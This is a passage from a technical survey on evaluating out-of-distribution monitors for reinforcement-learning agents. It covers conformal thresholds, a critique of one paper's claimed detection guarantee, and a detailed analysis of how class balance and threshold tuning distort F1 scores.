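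None of this controls the detection rate. A monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy the guarantee at 1% but detect only 1% of the faults. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) likewise notes that a weak detector's p-values can be valid but uninformative. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a high detection rate either. Hennhöfer and Preisach found that set-ups with equal AUROC could differ by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they caught, because a strict threshold uses only the very top of the score range.

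Limiting the false-alarm rate also doesn't limit the share of alarms that are false. To control that share, Hennhöfer and Preisach use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ samples, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the $k$ samples with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share $\alpha$ of the flags are then false. The procedure suits recorded logs better than a live monitor because it needs the whole batch. It can also fail when anomalies are few. With 1,000 calibration samples, a batch of 1,000 and $\alpha = 0.10$, it flags either no samples or at least ten. Even a perfect detector then finds only 3.1% of the anomalies on average if the batch contains five, but finds all of them if it contains ten.

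### A claimed guarantee on the detection rate

Prashant and colleagues apply conformal calibration to an agent's transitions and claim a guarantee on the detection rate itself. The user picks a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the monitor is supposed to detect a share $1-\delta$ of OOD transitions. It works as follows:

1. Train five networks, called conditional variational autoencoders, on transitions from the trained policy. Each network receives the next state with the current state as a label, compresses the next state into a short code and reconstructs it. Reconstruction should work best for transitions that were common in training. The action isn't a separate input, because the policy determines it from the current state.
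2. Run the agent for $M$ more steps in its normal environment and record all five reconstruction errors at each step. Sort the resulting $5M$ errors from smallest to largest.
3. Use the error at position $\lfloor \delta \times 5M \rfloor$ as the threshold $r$.
4. In deployment, compute the five errors for each new transition. Raise an alarm only if none of them is below $r$.

Suppose $M = 2{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The calibration set then holds 10,000 errors, the threshold is the 500th smallest, and the guaranteed detection rate is 95%. But about 95% of the errors on *normal* transitions are also at or above this threshold. An alarm requires all five networks' errors to be that high, so the false-alarm rate is somewhat lower than 95%. It can't fall below about 75%, because each network's error is below the threshold on an average of 5% of normal transitions, so at most about 25% of them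 have any error below it. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use several networks partly to reduce false alarms.

The problem seems to come from reversing the direction of the score. In the paper's general method, a high score means a good fit, and the method accepts scores above the $\delta$ quantile of the calibration scores, so it accepts a share $1-\delta$ of normal data. A high reconstruction error means a bad fit, so the equivalent rule would accept errors below the $(1-\delta)$ quantile. The paper's detector instead accepts errors below the $\delta$ quantile, so each network accepts only a share $\delta$ of normal data.

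What the clean calibration data do establish is an upper limit of roughly $1-\delta$ on the false-alarm rate. No OOD transition takes part in the calibration, so a guarantee on detection needs a further assumption about OOD errors:

$$\Pr\left(\min_{i \le 5} e_i < r \;\middle|\; \text{OOD}\right) \le \delta,$$

where $e_i$ is the error of network $i$. In words, at most a share $\delta$ of OOD transitions may give any of the five networks an error below the threshold. This is plausible for a violent fault that makes every error large. It isn't enough for OOD errors to be as large as normal ones, since the detection rate could then be as low as 75% in the example.

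The assumption could fail badly for some faults. Each network receives the state it has to reconstruct, so a network that has learned to copy its input well may also copy unfamiliar states. Mittag and colleagues warn that autoencoders in general have this weakness. A frozen sensor could produce transitions that are easier to reconstruct than normal ones. A guarantee on detection would require calibration on samples of the fault, and it would cover only new samples of that same fault.

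The experiments can't confirm the guarantee, because they measure AUROC, which doesn't depend on $\delta$. Prashant and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated environments: 1,000 with no change, 500 with random disturbances to the agent's actions and 500 with random physical parameters. They ended each episode at the first alarm. To test for state-based OOD conditions, they compared frequently and rarely visited states in the unchanged environment.

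| Environment | Rare states | Changed parameters | Disturbed actions | Average of both changes | PEDM, same average | DEXTER, same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.852 | 0.714 | 0.809 | 0.762 | 0.648 | 0.657 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 0.936 | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.671 |
| Pendulum | 0.797 | 0.696 | 0.770 | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.697 |
| CartPole | 0.771 | 0.737 | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.706 |

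The first four columns of figures are the AUROCs of the new detector. Its lead over PEDM and DEXTER is large on LunarLander and modest elsewhere, and DEXTER did better on disturbed actions in the other three environments. The paper's overall AUROCs, which run from 0.759 to 0.875, make the lead look bigger because they include the rare-state test for the new detector but not for PEDM or DEXTER, which were not designed for it. The new detector looks competitive, but a user shouldn't rely on the promised detection rate.

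### Computing F1 from counts

Once the threshold is fixed, the tester counts the correct alarms (TP, for true positives), the false alarms (FP) and the misses (FN). F1 is

$$\mathrm{F1} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, $\mathrm{TP}/(\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP})$, and detection rate, $\mathrm{TP}/(\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FN})$. It equals $2\mathrm{TP}/(2\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN})$, where the denominator is the number of alarms plus the number of OOD samples. The invented monitor from the background section, with 80 correct alarms, 45 false alarms and 20 misses, has an F1 of $160/225 = 0.71$. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two values. For the software-agent monitor with perfect precision and a detection rate of 11.3%, the ordinary average is 0.56, but F1 is 0.20.

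F1 is appealing partly because a single number makes it easy to rank monitors. It also describes the alarms an operator would receive at a particular threshold, whereas AUROC summarises all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

F1 is also harder to inflate than accuracy when most samples are easy negatives. The invented monitor is right on 935 of 1,000 samples, an accuracy of 93.5%, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would still get 90%. Its F1 would be 0. If the tester adds 9,000 uneventful ID steps on which the invented monitor stays silent, its accuracy rises to 99.4% and its F1 remains 0.71. (If the new steps caused false alarms at the old rate, F1 would fall, which is how the base rate affects it.)

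The same property has a drawback, because F1 doesn't count the ID samples on which the monitor correctly raises no alarm. The invented monitor had 855 such samples and 45 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 5%. With only 55 such samples and the same 45 false alarms, the rate would be 45%, but F1 would still be 0.71.

F1 also depends on which class the tester calls positive. If ID is the positive class, the 855 correct silences become true positives, the 20 misses become false positives and the 45 false alarms become false negatives. F1 is then $1{,}710/1{,}775 = 0.96$ for the same monitor on the same data. It is easy to score the wrong class by mistake. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, a successful run has the label 1 and a failed run the label 0, although an alarm is supposed to indicate failure. A tester who passed those labels to software that treats 1 as the positive class would measure how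 well the monitor detects success.

On a clean run, which contains no OOD samples, F1 is 0 if the monitor raises any alarm and undefined if it raises none, so the tester has to report false alarms on clean runs separately. The score also depends on whether the tester averages F1 over episodes or computes it from the total counts. Suppose a monitor has 90 correct alarms, 10 false alarms and 10 misses in one episode, and misses all 100 OOD steps in the next without raising an alarm. The F1 scores are 0.90 and 0, which average 0.45, but the total counts give 0.60. Mittag and colleagues compute their scores for each episode and then average them.

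### Choosing the threshold on the test set

A tester who has labelled OOD samples can try every threshold and report the highest F1. This makes the result too optimistic, partly because of chance. Measured F1 varies with the particular episodes in the test set, and the highest of many noisy values tends to be one that got lucky. If $\widehat{\mathrm{F1}}(c)$ is the measured value at threshold $c$, then

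$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_c \widehat{\mathrm{F1}}(c)\right] \ge \max_c \mathbb{E}\left[\widehat{\mathrm{F1}}(c)\right].$$

The gap is small when the test set has many independent episodes and can be large when it has few.

Picking the best run creates the same bias as picking the best threshold. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro ran each detector five times on altered versions of simple control tasks, and the main tables in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) list the best AUROC from those runs. For one detector on CartPole with eight times normal gravity, the best run scored 0.992 and the average was 0.824.

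Tuning on the test set also uses information that a deployed monitor doesn't have. In the invented example below, a tester has 100 ID samples and 100 samples of each of two faults.

| Threshold | False alarms | Strong fault detected | Weak fault detected | F1, strong fault | F1, weak fault | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 100 | 80 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| High | 2 | 98 | 30 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
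| Best for each fault | 2 or 30 | 98 | 80 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Choosing the best threshold separately for each fault gives an average of 0.87. Neither threshold achieves this on its own, and an operator can't switch between them without knowing which fault is about to happen.

The remedy is to choose the threshold on separate data and then keep it fixed. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) takes the first of these steps by trying every score in a labelled calibration set and keeping the one with the highest F1. The F1 measured at that threshold on new episodes is a fair estimate for faults like those in the calibration set, but it may be too high for other faults. The tester should split the data by episode, because steps from the same episode are so similar that the two sets would not be independent if each contained some of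 them. Thresholds set only from clean data are not tuned to particular faults, which is a good reason to prefer them when the faults in deployment are unknown.

### F1 in reinforcement learning studies

In 2020, Sedlmeier and colleagues used F1 as the main measure for their method, UBOOD, in one of the first studies of OOD detection for reinforcement learning agents. They tested it in a gridworld 12 squares wide and 4 high, where the agent walks from a start on the left to a goal on the right, and in a version of LunarLander with a movable landing pad. After training, they shifted the gridworld's start and goal columns, or the landing pad, further and further from their training positions. They counted samples from the training set-up as negatives and samples from the altered set-ups as positives, with 30 episodes for each.

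The best F1 on LunarLander was 0.903, from a network with ten output heads and an added fixed random network, on the set-up furthest from training. In the gridworld, the multi-head versions scored from 0.674 on the smallest change to 0.958 on the largest change that was scored. The dropout versions, which switch off random parts of a single network, scored between 0.020 and 0.738 in the gridworld and between 0.280 and 0.484 on LunarLander. If the two classes were of similar size, an F1 of 0.020 means the monitor caught at most about 2% of the OOD samples.

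The contrast between the two kinds of network is clear, but some of the rise from 0.674 to 0.958 probably came from more accurate labels. The smallest gridworld change shifts the five-column ranges for the start and goal by one column each. If positions are uniformly random, 64% of the episodes labelled OOD still have both the start and the goal within the training ranges, and F1 counts the lack of an alarm on these episodes as a miss. The fifth change, which produced the 0.958, is the first whose ranges don't overlap with the training ranges. The threshold also limited the scores. With a false-alarm rate of 16% and classes of equal size, even a monitor that caught every OOD sample would get an F1 of only 0.93.

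Zhang and colleagues gave F1 a smaller role a year later. They tested their Mahalanobis detector on six Atari games with three kinds of abnormal state: random noise, small changes designed to mislead the policy, and images from other games. Their main tables give accuracy, which is reasonable because half of the test states were abnormal and guessing would score 50%. On Breakout with images from Asterix, the standard version scored 50.4% and the robust version 90.6%. But the robust version, which estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly grouped part of the data, scored only 46.4% on Asterix with images from SpaceInvaders.

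Zhang and colleagues report F1 only in an appendix, alongside accuracy, for experiments in which the detector removed abnormal data during the agent's training. They found that better detection might improve the agent's reward only slightly, and suggested that other measures might be needed to capture a detector's effect.

Later studies of reinforcement learning monitors mostly use AUROC as their main metric. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro described UBOOD's F1 results but used AUROC for their own benchmark. Haider and colleagues used it to evaluate PEDM, and Prashant and colleagues used it to evaluate their conformal detector. Aljaafari and colleagues reported only AUROC and described it as common in the field. One likely reason is that AUROC lets researchers compare detectors without first agreeing on a threshold rule. But a detector that ranks samples well, and so has a high AUROC, can still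 be almost useless as an alarm if its threshold is badly set.

*OOD-RL-Bench* is a good example of how F1 is currently used. Mittag and colleagues include F1, precision and detection rate among the measures an evaluation must report, and their software calculates F1 for every combination of detector and fault. But they rank detectors by matched-time AUROC, and their published comparisons supplement it with precision-recall curves, false-alarm rates and detection delays rather than F1. Their November 2026 study also leads with AUROC.

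Related work on agents still uses F1 as a headline measure. *Automata from Agent Traces* reports an F1 of 0.904 for a monitor of software-writing agents and 0.776 for a monitor of airline customer-service agents. It also reports lift, which normally means precision divided by the base rate. The software monitor's lift was 1.02, so its alarms were hardly more likely to be correct than alarms raised at random. The airline monitor had a higher lift, 1.27, despite its lower F1.

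## How the base rate changes F1

If a tester adds more ID samples of the same kind to a test set, the monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, apart from sampling noise. F1 falls because the added samples produce false alarms but no correct detections. Two evaluations with different proportions of ID samples can therefore give the same monitor very different F1 scores, and can rank two monitors differently.

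### F1 from the two rates

Suppose a test set has $n$ OOD samples and $rn$ ID samples. A monitor with detection rate $T$ and false-alarm rate $F$ then produces $Tn$ correct alarms, $(1-T)n$ misses and $rFn$ false alarms. Putting these counts into the definition of F1 gives

$$\mathrm{F1} = \frac{2Tn}{2Tn + rFn + (1-T)n} = \frac{2T}{1+T+rF}.$$

The number of OOD samples cancels, and the class ratio $r$ appears only in the term $rF$, which is the number of false alarms per OOD sample. For the invented monitor from the earlier sections, with $T = 0.80$, $F = 0.05$ and $r = 9$, the formula gives $1.6/2.25 = 0.71$, the same value we got from the counts.

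Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives the more general $F_\beta$, which weights the detection rate more heavily when $\beta$ is above 1. In the notation used here (Williams defines $r$ the other way up) it is

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,T}{T + rF + \beta^2}.$$

The term $rF$ is still in the denominator, so changing $\beta$ doesn't remove the dependence on the base rate. Published versions of these formulas can be wrong, so it helps to check them against the counts. For example, Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, gives a formula for F1 that leaves out missed detections. With that formula, a monitor with no false alarms would score 1 even if it caught only one fault in a hundred.

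When OOD samples are common, $rF$ is small and F1 is close to a ceiling of $2T/(1+T)$, which depends only on the detection rate. F1 drops to half that ceiling when $r = (1+T)/F$. Once OOD samples are much rarer than that, F1 is roughly proportional to the base rate.

### Two monitors that change places

Hypothetical monitor A catches 90% of OOD samples and raises false alarms on 5% of ID samples. Hypothetical monitor B catches only 60% of OOD samples, but its false-alarm rate is 0.1%.

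| Base rate | ID samples per OOD sample | A: precision | A: F1 | B: precision | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.947 | 0.923 | 0.998 | 0.750 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.667 | 0.766 | 0.985 | 0.746 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.154 | 0.263 | 0.858 | 0.706 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.375 | 0.462 |

Monitor A's F1 drops from excellent to nearly zero as the base rate falls, even though the monitor itself doesn't change. At a base rate of 0.1%, 100,000 time steps include 100 OOD steps. Monitor A catches 90 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, while B catches 60 and raises about 100. A's F1 reaches half its ceiling at a base rate of 2.6%, and B's does so at 0.06%.

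The two monitors swap places somewhere between the first row and the third. Setting their F1 scores equal and solving for the class ratio gives

$$r^* = \frac{T_A - T_B}{T_B F_A - T_A F_B} = \frac{0.30}{0.0291} \approx 10.3,$$

which is a base rate of about 8.8%. A has the higher F1 above that and B has the higher F1 below it.

The F1 ranking of two monitors can change with the base rate only if one has the higher detection rate and the other has the higher precision. Precision equals $1/(1 + rF/T)$, so the monitor with the smaller $F/T$ has the higher precision at every base rate. If it also has the higher detection rate, it has the higher F1 at every base rate. A trade-off between detection rate and precision is common, and A and B could even be the same monitor at two thresholds.

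Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) show such a swap in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, where they plot the F1 of two classifiers on one dataset against the share of positives and the curves cross. They point out that a researcher could exploit this by choosing a class mix at which a favoured method beats its competitors. They recommend publishing the whole curve, which requires only $T$ and $F$, instead of a single F1 score.

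The formula also gives the exchange rate between detections and false alarms. For a fixed F1 of $k$, rearranging it gives

$$T = \frac{k\,(1 + rF)}{2-k},$$

a straight line on a plot of detection rate against false-alarm rate. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never Mind the Metrics*, animate how these lines move as the class mix changes. At $k = 0.75$ the slope is $0.6r$. With equal classes, a monitor can therefore make up for one extra percentage point of false alarms by catching 0.6 points more of the OOD samples. At a base rate of 1% it would have to catch 59 points more. A tester who changes the class mix is changing this exchange rate, usually without meaning to.

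*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (Li, 2024), a simulation study, suggests that the problem extends beyond hand-picked pairs. It compared 18 metrics across 156 data scenarios with different shares of positives. The metrics that depended least on that share ranked the models most consistently, and AUROC was the most consistent. Consistency isn't always desirable, however, because if A is better at one site and B at another, a metric that ranks them the same way at both must be wrong at one.

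### The score of a monitor that always alarms

A program that raises an alarm on every sample has $T = F = 1$. Its F1 is

$$\frac{2}{2+r} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi},$$

which is 0.02 at a base rate of 1%, 0.18 at 10% and 0.67 at 50%. No monitor without information can do better. If a monitor raises alarms at random on a share $q$ of all samples, then $T = F = q$ and its F1 is $2\pi q/(\pi + q)$, which increases with $q$. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a classifier with no information always maximises its expected F1 by labelling everything positive, whatever the base rate.

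With the before-and-after labels of *OOD-RL-Bench*, 66.8% of the steps are OOD, and a constant alarm would have an F1 of 0.80. Monitor B would score only 0.75, even though it catches most of the faulty steps with almost no false alarms. Any monitor whose detection rate $T$ is below the base rate $\pi$ has a lower F1 than a constant alarm, even if it raises no false alarms. Its F1 is at most $2T/(1+T)$, which is less than the constant alarm's $2\pi/(1+\pi)$.

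This almost certainly happened to PEDM, which had the best matched-time AUROC of the eight detectors in that benchmark. Mittag and colleagues report that, with PEDM's cautious threshold, its first alarm after onset came an average of 272 steps into the 334 faulty ones, counting an episode without an alarm as 334. It therefore raised alarms on at most 19% of the OOD steps on average, which limits its average F1 to about 0.31, less than half of what a constant alarm would score.

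An F1 score is hard to interpret without this baseline. A score of 0.75 is strong at a base rate of 1% but poor at 66.8%, although a poor F1 doesn't always mean a poor monitor, as monitor B shows.

### How a test set acquires its base rate

Someone usually decides how many images of each class to include in a dataset of photographs, but in reinforcement learning the proportion of each class often results from choices made for other reasons.

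The onset time is one such choice. Mittag and colleagues put the fault a third of the way through the episode so that each episode would have a substantial normal phase and a long faulty one. On these steps, monitor A would have an F1 of 0.935 and monitor B 0.750. If the fault began at step 475 instead, only 5% of the steps would be OOD, A would fall to 0.632 and B would be almost unchanged at 0.741. Moving the onset would be enough to reverse the ranking. (This calculation keeps the detection rates fixed. In practice, a late onset would also reduce the detection rate of any monitor that needs a window of faulty readings before it responds.)

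The mix of runs also changes the base rate. Suppose a tester adds the clean twins, in full, to 20 of these faulty episodes. The number of OOD steps stays at 6,680, but the number of ID steps rises from 3,320 to 13,320. This halves the base rate to 33.4%, and the F1 of a constant alarm falls from 0.80 to 0.50. Pooling faults raises the base rate. In the robot-arm experiments of Haider and colleagues, half of the episodes are OOD when each disturbance is tested on its own, and 83% are OOD when all five are pooled.

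Episode length is harder to control because it depends on what the agent does after the fault. If a lander crashes 84 steps after a fault at step 166, the episode has 250 steps and only 33.6% of them are OOD. If the fault leaves the lander hovering until the time limit, most of the steps are OOD. The severity of a fault can therefore change F1 by changing the episode's length, as well as by making the fault easier or harder to detect. Some evaluations also end an episode at the first alarm, as Prashant and colleagues did. The number of steps in each class then depends on the monitor, so two monitors tested on the same set-ups are scored at different base rates.

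The table compares the class mixes of several published tests.

| Test | Source of the two classes | Share of OOD samples | F1 of a constant alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittag and colleagues, before and after onset | Fault from step 166 of 500 | 66.8% | 0.80 |
| Mittag and colleagues, matched times | Each faulty step has a clean counterpart | 50% | 0.67 |
| Nasvytis and colleagues | Fault starts at a random step and lasts to the end | 50% on average | 0.67 |
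| Zhang and colleagues | Equal numbers of normal and abnormal states | 50% | 0.67 |
| Sedlmeier and colleagues | Episodes from the training set-up and from an altered one | Not reported | Unknown |

The 50% OOD share in Nasvytis and colleagues' tests is an average over very different episodes. They start the anomaly anywhere from five steps after the beginning to five steps before the end, so the OOD share of a 200-step episode can range from about 2.5% to 97.5%. If F1 were computed for each episode, a detector that always raises an alarm would score anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. The average is also 50% only if faulty episodes run as long as normal ones, and a pole that falls over early would reduce the OOD share. None of this affects their published results much, because they rank detectors by AUROC and detection time.

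In each of these tests with a known mix, at least half the samples are OOD. A machine in regular use should have a far smaller share. If one episode in a thousand contained a fault like those in *OOD-RL-Bench*, the base rate would be 0.067%. Monitor A's F1 would then fall from 0.935 in the benchmark to 0.02, and monitor B's from 0.750 to 0.39.

### Could class counts explain UBOOD's rising scores?

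Class counts, as well as the more accurate labels, may have contributed to the rise in UBOOD's gridworld scores from 0.674 to 0.958. Sedlmeier and colleagues interpret such increases as evidence that stronger anomalies are easier to classify. But they don't report the episode lengths or the number of samples in each class, so the base rate may have changed along with the strength of the anomaly.

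The reward scheme suggests that the base rate did change. Each step in the gridworld costs one point, and reaching the goal earns 100 points and ends the episode, so a lower return usually means a longer episode. Sedlmeier and colleagues plot returns for one of the ensemble versions, and these fall as the changes get larger. An agent that wanders in search of a displaced goal produces more OOD samples per episode, which raises F1 even if the monitor's two rates stay the same. However, the first few changes also move the start and the goal closer together, which shortens the route for an agent that can still find the goal and so has the opposite effect.

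Class counts alone are unlikely to explain the whole increase. F1 can't exceed $2T/(1+T)$, so a score of 0.958 requires a detection rate $T$ of at least 92% at any class mix. If the detection rate stayed constant, the number of OOD samples per ID sample would have to increase at least elevenfold for F1 to rise from 0.674 to 0.958. If the classes were equal in size on the smallest change, the monitor would also have had to raise alarms on most of the ID samples.

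A smaller contribution from the base rate is quite possible. A monitor with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has an F1 of 0.90 when the classes are equal and 0.95 when there are four times as many OOD samples as ID samples. The F1 of 0.958 is some evidence for such a contribution, because it implies at most 0.088 false alarms per OOD sample. Either the false-alarm rate was below 9%, well under the 16% that normally distributed uncertainties would give, or OOD samples outnumbered ID ones.

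The lowest score, 0.674, is the more worrying one, because a constant alarm would have scored 0.667 if the classes were equal in size. The overlap with the training positions could explain why the monitor struggled, but without the class counts a reader can't tell whether it did better than a constant alarm.

### The threshold that maximises F1

The base rate also determines which threshold gives the highest F1. Suppose a monitor has raised $a$ alarms, of which $c$ are correct, on a test set with $n$ OOD samples. Then

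$$\mathrm{F1} = \frac{2c}{a+n}.$$

Now lower the threshold slightly so that the monitor also raises alarms on $m$ more samples, a share $p$ of which are OOD. The numerator grows by $2pm$ and the denominator by $m$. The fraction increases if $2pm/m$ is larger than the current F1, which means $p > \mathrm{F1}/2$. It is therefore worth lowering the threshold until the next samples have a probability of being OOD equal to half the F1 already achieved:

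$$p^* = \frac{\mathrm{F1}_{\max}}{2}.$$

Lipton and colleagues prove this rule for classifiers that output accurate probabilities, and *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives it by calculus. Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold on the probability is never above 0.5. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that a threshold on the monitor's score can achieve the same maximum F1 even if the score isn't a probability, as long as it ranks samples in the same order as the true probability.

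The next table shows how the best threshold changes with the base rate for an invented monitor. Its scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for ID samples and on 3 for OOD samples. Its AUROC is 0.98 at every base rate.

| Base rate | Best threshold on the score | Probability of OOD at that score | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
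| 66.8% | 1.24 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 10.8% | 0.954 |
| 50% | 1.46 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 7.3% | 0.933 |
| 10% | 2.11 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.7% | 0.826 |
| 1% | 2.77 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.28% | 0.633 |
| 0.1% | 3.35 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.04% | 0.411 |

As OOD samples become rarer, the threshold on the score rises, while the same cut-off expressed as a probability of being OOD falls. When OOD samples are rare, even a high score leaves a considerable chance that the sample is in-distribution, so a higher score is needed to reach a given probability.

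In simulations that kept the score distributions of the two classes fixed, Nikolopoulos found that the best threshold for F1, on a score between 0 and 1, rose from about 0.55 when one case in a hundred was positive to about 0.99 when one in a million was. With real forecasts of loan defaults, the best threshold ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 as he reduced the share of defaults from 6.6% to 0.1%. At the lowest share, with only 42 defaults, it also varied widely between random resamples. An OOD test set with 20 onsets has even less independent evidence.

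A threshold tuned on one class mix can perform badly on another. In the table, a tester with the *OOD-RL-Bench* mix would choose a threshold of 1.24 and report an F1 of 0.954. At a base rate of 0.1%, that threshold gives an F1 of 0.017, while the same monitor could reach 0.411 with a threshold of 3.35.

Maximising F1 can make a weak monitor raise alarms almost constantly. If the OOD scores were centred on 0.5 instead of 3, the AUROC would be 0.64. With equal numbers of ID and OOD samples, the best threshold for F1 would then cause false alarms on 87% of ID samples. The F1 would be 0.673, only slightly above the 0.667 of a monitor that always raises an alarm.

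Averaging F1 scores can hide such thresholds. Lipton and colleagues studied a system that assigns 26,853 subject labels to medical articles, with a separate threshold for each label and an F1 averaged over labels. If the system loses the features that predict a rare label, the threshold that maximises this average makes it assign the label frequently. A monitor tuned separately for each type of fault could likewise frequently flag faults it can't detect, with little effect on the average F1.

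Maximizing F1 also makes the right decision about one sample depend on all the others. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a sample has a 10% chance of being positive. It should be labeled positive if every other sample in the batch is less likely to be positive. In a large batch where all the others have a 50% chance, the highest possible F1 is about 2/3, the threshold is 1/3, and the same sample should be labeled negative. For an agent's monitor, the correct response to a strange sensor reading would depend on how many other strange readings the tester included. That is reasonable when ranking search results, which F1 was designed for, but hard to justify when deciding whether to stop a robot.

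### When the dependence is a merit

Defenders of F1 usually argue that operators care about the base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, about one in 57 of monitor A's alarms is correct, and operators would soon start ignoring the monitor. About three in eight of B's alarms are correct. F1 puts B far ahead, which is probably the right choice for an operator who has to investigate every alarm. $T - F$, which leaves out the base rate, would put A ahead by 0.85 to 0.60 however rare faults were. Li notes that critics of AUROC make the same complaint, that it doesn't account for how rare positives are.

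Li answers that precision is not a property of the model, so a measure of the model's quality shouldn't depend on it. The disagreement is mostly about what the score is for. Removing the base rate makes sense for a researcher testing whether a new detector separates familiar from unfamiliar conditions better than an old one, but an operator choosing a monitor for a particular machine has good reason to include it, provided it is that machine's base rate.

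This condition is the weak point of the defence. Brabec and colleagues say that evaluations usually assume the test set has the same class mix as the real world, and that this assumption often fails. Selection can bias the test set, large samples of rare events are expensive to collect, and sometimes there is no single real-world mix, as when a disease is more common in some places than others. All three problems are likely with OOD monitors. If one episode in a thousand contains a fault, a test set with 20 faulty episodes and a realistic class mix needs 20,000 episodes. Experimenters inject faults to avoid running that many, and the 66.8% base rate in the lander test is not an estimate of how often landers malfunction.

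The defence is strongest for logs of real operation in which the faults occurred naturally. F1 then describes how useful the alarms were on that machine over that period. But if better maintenance cut the base rate from 1% to 0.5%, monitor A's F1 would fall from 0.263 to 0.152, even though the monitor hadn't changed.

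## Restating a result for the base rate in deployment

A reader who knows a monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate can calculate its F1 at any base rate without rerunning the monitor. Many papers report precision and detection rate (usually called recall) but not the false-alarm rate, which a reader can still calculate if the paper gives the base rate of its test set. The resulting F1 is reliable only if the monitor has the same detection and false-alarm rates in deployment as in the test, and if the test included enough clean data to measure the false-alarm rate.

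### Converting a published result

Let $P$ be the published precision, $T$ the detection rate and $\pi$ the share of OOD samples in the test set. Correct alarms make up a share $\pi T$ of all samples, and there are $(1-P)/P$ false alarms for each correct one. Dividing the false alarms by the share of ID samples, $1-\pi$, gives the false-alarm rate:

$$F = \frac{\pi T (1-P)}{P(1-\pi)}.$$

With $\pi_d$ as the base rate in deployment, the new precision and F1 are

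$$P_d = \frac{\pi_d T}{\pi_d T + (1-\pi_d)F}, \qquad \mathrm{F1}_d = \frac{2P_dT}{P_d+T}.$$

Suppose a paper reports a precision of 0.947 and a detection rate of 0.90 for monitor A, on a test set with equal numbers of OOD and in-distribution steps. The first formula gives $F = 0.90 \times 0.053/0.947 = 0.050$. If 1% of the steps in deployment are OOD, precision falls to $0.009/(0.009+0.0495) = 0.154$ and F1 falls from 0.923 to 0.263.

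A published F1 alone is not enough to calculate the F1 at a different base rate. With equal numbers of OOD and in-distribution samples, an F1 of 0.923 could come from a monitor that catches 85.7% of OOD samples with no false alarms, or from one that catches all of them with a false-alarm rate of 16.7%. At a base rate of 1%, the first would still score 0.923, but the second would score 0.108. If the paper also gives the detection rate $T$, the precision is $P = \mathrm{F1}\cdot T/(2T-\mathrm{F1})$.

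Rounding can also make the conversion inaccurate when precision is close to 1. Monitor B, which catches 60% of OOD samples with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, has a precision of 0.998 on equal classes. Any precision between 0.9975 and 0.9985 rounds to that figure, so the monitor's precision at a base rate of 0.1% could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.40. A paper that rounded to two decimals would print 1.00, and the reader would calculate a false-alarm rate of zero. Authors can avoid this by publishing the four counts.

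Since the true base rate is seldom known, it is better to calculate the result for a range of rates. For monitor A:

| OOD share in deployment | False alarms per correct alarm | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 0.486 | 0.632 |
| 2% | 2.7 | 0.269 | 0.414 |
| 1% | 5.5 | 0.154 | 0.263 |
| 0.5% | 11 | 0.083 | 0.152 |
| 0.2% | 28 | 0.035 | 0.067 |
| 0.05% | 111 | 0.009 | 0.018 |

Brabec and colleagues recommend plotting such results with the base rate on a logarithmic axis, so that the results at low base rates stay readable.

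The same calculation can be done for real detectors using a November 2026 study by Mittag and colleagues, which reports each detector's false-alarm rate at the threshold where it catches 95% of OOD steps. The average rate was 12.8% for their new detector, the best of the fifteen, and 22.0% for PEDM. With equal classes, these rates correspond to F1 scores of about 0.91 and 0.88. If 1% of steps were OOD, the F1 scores would be about 0.13 and 0.08, and about 7% and 4% of the alarms would be correct. These figures are rough because the published rates are averages over many policies and faults. It would be hard to tell from the new detector's AUROC of 0.958 that so few of its alarms would be correct.

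Some testers instead discard samples until the test set has the class mix they want. Brabec and colleagues show the problem with this, using an image classifier that picks out agama lizards. One image in a thousand showed an agama. They randomly discarded images without one until the share was one in a hundred, which left 5,000 images, and repeated this 30 times. The precision-recall curves varied considerably between draws, although the classifier never changed. Discarding samples would do more harm in an OOD test set, because the tester would usually have to discard OOD samples. Reducing the share of OOD steps to 1% under the before-and-after labels of *OOD-RL-Bench* would mean keeping about 34 of the 6,680 OOD steps for each fault, whereas the formula uses all of them.

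Balayla (2021), in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems*, proposes a warning level for the base rate:

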